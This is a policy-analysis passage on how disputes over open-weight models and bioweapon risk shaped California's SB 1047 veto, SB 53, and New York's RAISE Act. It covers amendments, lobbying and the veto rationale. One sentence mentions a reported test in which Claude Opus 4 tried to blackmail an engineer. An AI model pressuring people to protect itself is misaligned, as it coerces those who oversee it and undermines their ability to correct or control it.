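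His point about use does not apply well to biological weapons. Someone planning an attack would probably ask a general-purpose model questions at home, which need not involve a hospital, bank or power station. A law that applied only to high-risk settings would not cover this case.

Newsom came closest to addressing the dispute over evidence when he wrote that regulation had to rest on "empirical evidence and science" and keep pace with what AI systems could do. He praised federal work to guard against "demonstrable risks to public safety", a phrase that also appears in Lofgren's letter. He may have shared her doubts about mass casualties, but he did not say that the danger from biology was exaggerated. He rejected the view that there was no problem to solve, and agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

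Newsom had heard from investors, members of Congress and open-source groups who all wanted the bill stopped. Their complaints about open models had clearly changed its text, as the June and August amendments show. It is much harder to tell whether those complaints also influenced his veto. The reasons he gave would have applied equally to a bill about closed models alone, but a veto message includes only the reasons a governor is willing to defend in public.

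Wiener called the veto a setback for everyone who believed in oversight of large corporations, according to TechRepublic's *California Governor Vetoes Proposed AI Safety Bill*. The same day, Newsom announced that a group of experts, including Fei-Fei Li, would help the state develop "workable guardrails".

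## Whether the split weakened later frontier AI laws

One explanation for the veto of SB 1047 and the milder laws that followed is that supporters of regulation chose the wrong argument. On this view, basing their case on bioweapons and open weights turned people who wanted some AI regulation into opponents. Mozilla seems to be an example, since its president asked the Senate for binding rules in 2023 and the organisation opposed SB 1047 a year later.

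### What the claim requires

This explanation is right only if the argument reduced support for the bills, and if that loss of support changed their text or whether they became law. Another argument that would have worked better must also have been available. This last condition is the hardest to show, because nobody can rerun the debate with a different argument.

The claim combines two complaints that need separate evidence. Some people objected that the rules would burden open models, while others doubted that the models could help anyone make a biological weapon. A developer may take the danger seriously and still oppose a shutdown duty it cannot meet, or find the danger absurd and still tolerate a law that only requires a report.

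Evidence on whether the split weakened later laws could come from the timing of the opposition, the reasons opponents gave, the changes legislators made to their drafts, and the legislators' later statements. All of it needs some caution. Opponents tend to give the reasons most likely to persuade a governor, and a senator whose bill has failed would rather blame a smear campaign than his own choice of argument.

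### How participants explained the fight

Zoe Lofgren, a senior Democrat who wanted safeguards against bioweapons but not the ones in SB 1047, is a good example of a lost ally. She came closest to making the whole complaint at the time. She doubted the evidence on mass casualties, worried about open models and objected that the bill was skewed towards hypothetical existential risks. In her letter to Wiener, published by the House Science Committee Democrats, she wrote that it largely ignored misinformation, discrimination, deepfakes, lost jobs and environmental damage. She and other members of Congress told the speaker of the Assembly that federal rules should instead control the physical tools needed to make bioweapons, and that a Californian restriction would not stop people in another state from publishing modified models.

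Kate Brennan of the AI Now Institute, whose colleague Amba Kak had signed Mozilla's 2023 statement, also thought such bills focused on the wrong harms. Government Technology's *N.Y. State Bill Could Revive Dead California AI Bill*, a reprint of an MIT Technology Review article from January 2025, quotes her as broadly supporting any effort to hold large models accountable. She did not dispute the biology, but she said that defining critical harm only by catastrophes overlooked surveillance at work, injuries caused by algorithmic management and the strain that data centres put on power grids. She also expected industry to lobby against even the lightest regulation, which suggests that a different argument would not have prevented opposition.

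On the other side, Andrew Ng's company DeepLearning.AI published a letter celebrating the veto, *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source*. The letter thanks the experts, engineers and activists who fought the bill, and warns that open source "came closer to taking a major blow than many people realize". But campaigners tend to believe their campaigns mattered, and Newsom's veto message never mentioned open source.

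In October 2025, Wiener said on *Scaling Laws* (Frazier, Rozenshtein and Wiener, 2025), a podcast from the legal website Lawfare, that he had sent an outline of SB 1047 to investors and technology executives in 2023 and got little response. He said hardly anyone discussed the bill for about three months after he introduced it. Then a few prominent Twitter accounts that favoured faster AI development "had a meltdown". He said he made large amendments on open source and the shutdown duty, mainly in response to the open-source community.

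This is good evidence that complaints about open models changed the text. It is weaker evidence about bioweapons, because the bill had also covered them during the quiet months, though few people may have read it then. Wiener thought both sides had imagined a much bigger bill than the one he wrote. He also said he had lost supporters in the fight. But he cited polls showing nearly 80% of Californians in favour, and even higher support among technology workers, so any allies he lost were organised groups rather than the public. Kevin Frazier, one of his interviewers, doubted that polls about AI mean much, since most people know little about the subject.

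The sponsors of New York's RAISE Act, Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores, clearly thought the bioweapon argument helped their case. In July 2025 Sam Altman of OpenAI warned that AI's ability to create biological threats was becoming significant. Gounardes and Bores cited his warning when they urged the governor to sign the bill, under a headline about preventing "AI-generated bioweapons" (*Sen. Gounardes & AM Bores*, 2025). They blamed the opposition on big technology companies and venture capitalists, whom they accused of paying for a disinformation campaign.

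Bores also used the example to answer objections about open source. In *The RAISE Act*, a 2025 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he asked whether there was any capability that developers should not release openly, and suggested that most people would agree the ability to produce powerful bioweapons was one. Anyone who agrees has accepted that a developer should consider the risk before publishing weights. The example works well because it doesn't require anyone to believe that an existing model is dangerous, and Bores himself thought that none was.

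### SB 53

After the veto, Newsom asked three academics and policy experts to lead a working group on frontier models. They were Fei-Fei Li, who had criticised SB 1047, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley. By Wiener's count, the group included two opponents of his bill and one person more sympathetic to it. While they worked, Wiener introduced SB 53 with the two least controversial parts of the old bill, protection for whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. He added transparency rules after the group reported in June 2025.

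The sceptics' main idea entered the new law through this group. Its report, by Bommasani and others, advised legislators to focus on marginal risk compared with earlier technologies such as search engines. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's September 2025 analysis, *SB 53*, the bill defined catastrophic risk with this advice in mind. The committee argued that bioweapons met this standard because a search engine might direct someone to information about deadly pathogens, but a frontier model could combine the information and guide the user through making one.

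The committee's evidence for this was poor. Its paragraph on biological weapons cites only the MIT classroom exercise of 2023 and says the chatbots generated detailed protocols, but the students had reported outlines and references to published protocols. Better evidence was available in Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, which describes a trial of weapons planning. The committee cited the document for a different experiment, in which the model tried to blackmail an engineer. If doubts about the biology had been a serious obstacle to legislation, an analysis this weak should have caused trouble for SB 53. The bill passed later that month, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he had vetoed SB 1047.

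AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the law. Its first example of catastrophic risk is a model that gives "expert-level assistance" with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, if one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage. The law exempts information that people can get in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. A developer therefore cannot claim the exemption because an earlier open model already provides the information. SB 1047 had ruled out only the largest models as alternative sources.

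The law applies to open and closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and publishing weights counts as deploying a model. A company with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and summarise its risk assessment by the time it releases a model. It has to withhold a dangerous model only if its own framework commits it to doing so. It does not have to switch off copies or prevent other people from removing safeguards, and its framework has to cover security only for "unreleased" weights.

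These terms met most of the objections that open developers had raised to SB 1047. They also left a gap in addressing bioweapon risks. A smaller company with a model above the computing threshold has to publish only basic facts, such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses. It could release the weights of a model that was very good at virology without mentioning biology. The legislature acknowledged in the law's opening findings that models from smaller companies might become dangerous and require more legislation.

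SB 53 became much weaker on its way through the legislature. After the Assembly committee approved an earlier version 10 to 0, Wiener narrowed the bill to satisfy opponents. He removed independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. He also raised the revenue threshold from $100 million, removed the attorney general's power to change which developers the law covered, and added the exemption for public information.

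Apart from that exemption, these cuts had little to do with open weights or biology. Audits and fines burden a closed developer as much as an open one. The working group had paid attention to marginal risk, but it had also stressed independent evaluation and warned against thresholds based on a company's size. On both points the bill moved away from the advice of experts sympathetic to open models and towards what large companies wanted or could easily accept.

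The opponents had also changed. The committee's registered opponents include the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, the Chamber of Progress and the Consumer Technology Association. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer and Communications Industry Association said they would oppose the bill unless Wiener amended it. The list does not include Mozilla, EleutherAI, Hugging Face, a16z, Y Combinator, Meta or the AI Alliance, all of which had complained about SB 1047. Some may have been satisfied, and others may have left trade associations to oppose the bill for them. AllMind's *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI’s dangers*, an automated summary of a press interview, names Meta as a supporter, but the committee's list does not.

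The three trade associations that wanted amendments raised open source, asking Wiener to state that a developer's obligations end when an unaffiliated party substantially modifies its model. But this was one of several requests, alongside others about trade secrets, whistleblowers and fines, and the enacted duties contain no such statement.

KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt* reports that Anthropic, which had declined to support SB 1047 until Wiener amended it, was the first large AI company to endorse SB 53. Anthropic praised the bill for requiring disclosure instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the year before. Labour unions, the University of California and Tech Oversight California, which campaigns against the power of large technology companies, also supported it. These groups backed SB 53 even though biological weapons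 were still the first harm in the bill.

### The RAISE Act

Bores, a former data scientist with a master's degree in computer science, drafted his bill in response to the criticism of SB 1047, about 95% of which he said he had accepted. He then sent two drafts to five or six leading AI companies for comment. The bill had no shutdown duty, so it avoided California's biggest dispute with open developers.

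Bores called the bill "agnostic" about open source. His interviewer, Nathan Labenz, pointed out that a neutral rule is still harder on open developers. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), as Gounardes introduced it in March, forbade a large developer to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and required the developer's safety plan to consider how others might modify the model. Labenz expected that Meta might have to hold back a future Llama model because it had no way to show the model was safe. Bores thought no responsible board would publish such a model anyway, and said he would change the law if it started to shut down open source.

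The bill focused even more on weapons than SB 1047 had. It covered only two routes to critical harm: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and serious crimes committed by a model acting largely on its own. Bores left out people using models for cyberattacks because he thought it was probably too late to prevent that. Both houses passed the bill in June 2025.

Before they did, its sponsors dropped the audits and the protections for whistleblowers. They also made it harder to hold a developer responsible for what someone else did with its model. Under the March version, a developer could be held responsible if it had made the harm substantially easier or more likely. The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) required the developer's conduct to be a substantial factor, the other person's conduct to be a foreseeable and probable consequence,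 and the harm to be reasonably preventable. This change helped open developers considerably, because it would be hard to argue that a terrorist attack was a probable result of publishing a model. It would have helped closed developers too, and the text doesn't show who asked for it.

The penalties also changed. They had been 5% of the cost of the computing used to train a developer's frontier models for a first violation and 15% for a later one. They became fixed maximums of $10 million and $30 million, which were more lenient for developers that had spent over $200 million on that computing and stricter for those that had spent less.

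Governor Kathy Hochul then demanded bigger changes. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), she reportedly threatened to replace the whole text with California's law or veto the bill. She signed the bill in December 2025, after the legislature agreed to amend it, and the amendments on 27 March 2026. They take effect in January 2027. The New York State Senate (2026) text copies California's definition of catastrophic risk almost word for word, including the exemption for public information.

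| Provision | SB 53 as enacted | RAISE as passed, June 2025 | RAISE as amended, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological harm | Expert-level help with a weapon; more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion of damage | Creation or use of a weapon; at least 100 people killed or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion of damage | As in California |
| Exemption for public information | Yes | No | Yes |
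| Ban on releasing a model with an unreasonable risk | No | Yes | No |
| Duty to test what others could do by modifying the model | Not expressly | Yes | Not expressly |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million | $10 million, then $30 million | Lower than in the bill as passed |

Hochul's deal removed the ban on unreasonably risky releases, the provision most likely to stop someone from publishing dangerous weights. Her stated reason was that the bill imposed broad obligations on large models "without adequate specificity" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). This objection applies to open and closed models alike. *New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety* (Ha, 2025) reports that she proposed the changes after lobbying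 by the technology industry.

### Other explanations

Companies that sold closed models had their own reasons to oppose these laws. Transformer's *Wiener* describes a town hall where Wiener had to deny that technology giants had drafted SB 1047, an accusation similar to open developers' suspicions in 2023. Google, OpenAI and Meta all opposed the bill. Google and OpenAI made their money from closed models, so a dispute over open weights cannot explain their opposition. Wiener complained that the leading companies had promised governments to test their models for safety, then objected when he tried to make that promise law. The open-source campaign may still have had an effect, but SB 1047 would have had powerful opponents even if it had exempted every open model.

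Fear of losing to China became much more prominent after the veto, when DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, but it was not always used to argue for weaker laws. The trade associations that criticised SB 53 cited DeepSeek as proof that a small company could build a powerful and risky model, and argued that the bill should not concentrate on large developers. Others cited competition with China to argue for less regulation and more American open models.

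The result of the 2024 election may have affected the later laws, but it cannot explain Newsom's veto, which came more than five weeks before the vote. Wiener said the new administration wanted "pure accelerationism", and one of his interviewers, Alan Rozenshtein, thought political momentum had moved away from AI safety over the previous six to twelve months. But the election also gave states a reason to act. Scott Kohler of the Carnegie Endowment, who had followed SB 1047, expected uncertainty about Congress to lead more states to legislate.

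In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI, which both OpenAI and a16z had supported. The Senate removed the moratorium after opposition from both parties. Later that year the White House issued an executive order that threatened states with lawsuits and the loss of federal broadband money over their AI laws. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* calls RAISE the first major state AI law to pass despite that order. The moratorium was a form of federal pre-emption, the replacement of state rules with national ones or none. It would have blocked state rules on discrimination and chatbots for children as well as those on frontier models, so the bioweapons argument probably did not provoke it.

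At about the same time, in August 2025, a group of political committees called Leading the Future announced it would spend $100 million to support candidates friendly to the AI industry and oppose those it thought were holding AI back. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *OpenAI’s president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million Silicon*, lists OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and a16z among its backers. The group planned to start in New York, California, Illinois and Ohio. Its model was Fairshake, a cryptocurrency group that had helped defeat Senator Sherrod Brown in 2024 and spent $10 million against a Senate candidate in California.

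Leading the Future came too late to affect SB 1047 or the New York legislature's vote on RAISE. It could have influenced Wiener's last amendments to SB 53 in early September and Hochul's negotiations that winter, since an elected governor would be unlikely to ignore $100 million. But there is no direct evidence that it did. In 2023 a16z had campaigned for open models, and many open developers suspected OpenAI of wanting rules that would crush them. Two years later a16z and OpenAI's president were both funding Leading the Future. They presumably cared more about limiting regulation in general than about whether it favoured open or closed models.

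### A judgement for each law

| Law | Effect of complaints about open weights | Effect of doubts about bioweapons |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, text | Clear effect | None shown |
| SB 1047, veto | Plausible effect | Plausible effect |
| SB 53 | Plausible effect | Plausible effect, mainly on wording |
| RAISE, as passed | Plausible effect | None shown |
| RAISE, Hochul's changes | None shown, except through California's text | None shown, except through California's text |

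Only the first entry for SB 1047 rests on all four kinds of evidence. Open developers objected to the shutdown duty and the rules on modified models, Wiener changed both soon afterwards, and he later said he did so because of their feedback. "Weakened" does not quite describe the shutdown amendments, however, because they removed a duty that no open developer could have fulfilled.

The doubts about biology may have contributed to the veto through Lofgren, since Newsom echoed her phrase about "demonstrable" risks. But the main reason he gave was the size of the models, and that reason did not depend on any view of the biology.

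If the split weakened SB 53, it probably did so indirectly. Wiener said that a law based on liability "didn't fly", so he wrote one based on transparency. Open developers were among those who had stopped the liability-based law, so their objections may have helped to remove the duty to prevent harm. Objections from OpenAI, Google and the chambers of commerce may have helped too, and the record doesn't show how much influence each group had. Hochul then used California's milder law as her model, so New York's law could have been weakened as well.

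Comparing SB 1047 with SB 53 suggests that open developers cared more about what a law required of them than about the reason legislators gave for it. Both bills listed weapons first among the harms, but SB 53 dropped the duties that open developers feared, and the best-known open-source groups were no longer listed as opponents. If the bioweapon argument had alienated them, they would likely have objected again. The comparison is imperfect because SB 53 was easier on everyone.

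It is harder to say whether another argument would have won more allies. Garry Tan of Y Combinator, who had mocked SB 1047's supporters, backed Wiener's 2026 bill to stop the largest technology companies from stifling smaller competitors, according to Semafor's *California Sen. Wiener on a new AI bill*. Competition had been the open-source camp's main concern since 2023, so an argument about corporate power could persuade people whom a warning about pandemics did not. But the bill protects the kind of company Tan invests in, so his support does not show that he would have accepted safety duties for those companies if Wiener had justified them differently.

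New York may provide a clearer test. In May 2026 Gounardes introduced a bill that would have the state set minimum standards for large developers' safety frameworks, to prevent unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk (LegiList, *S 10456*, 2026). It would restore some of the substance that RAISE lost. If the bill advances, open developers will have to decide whether to oppose it, and the evidence that models help with written biological work is now much stronger than it was in 2023.
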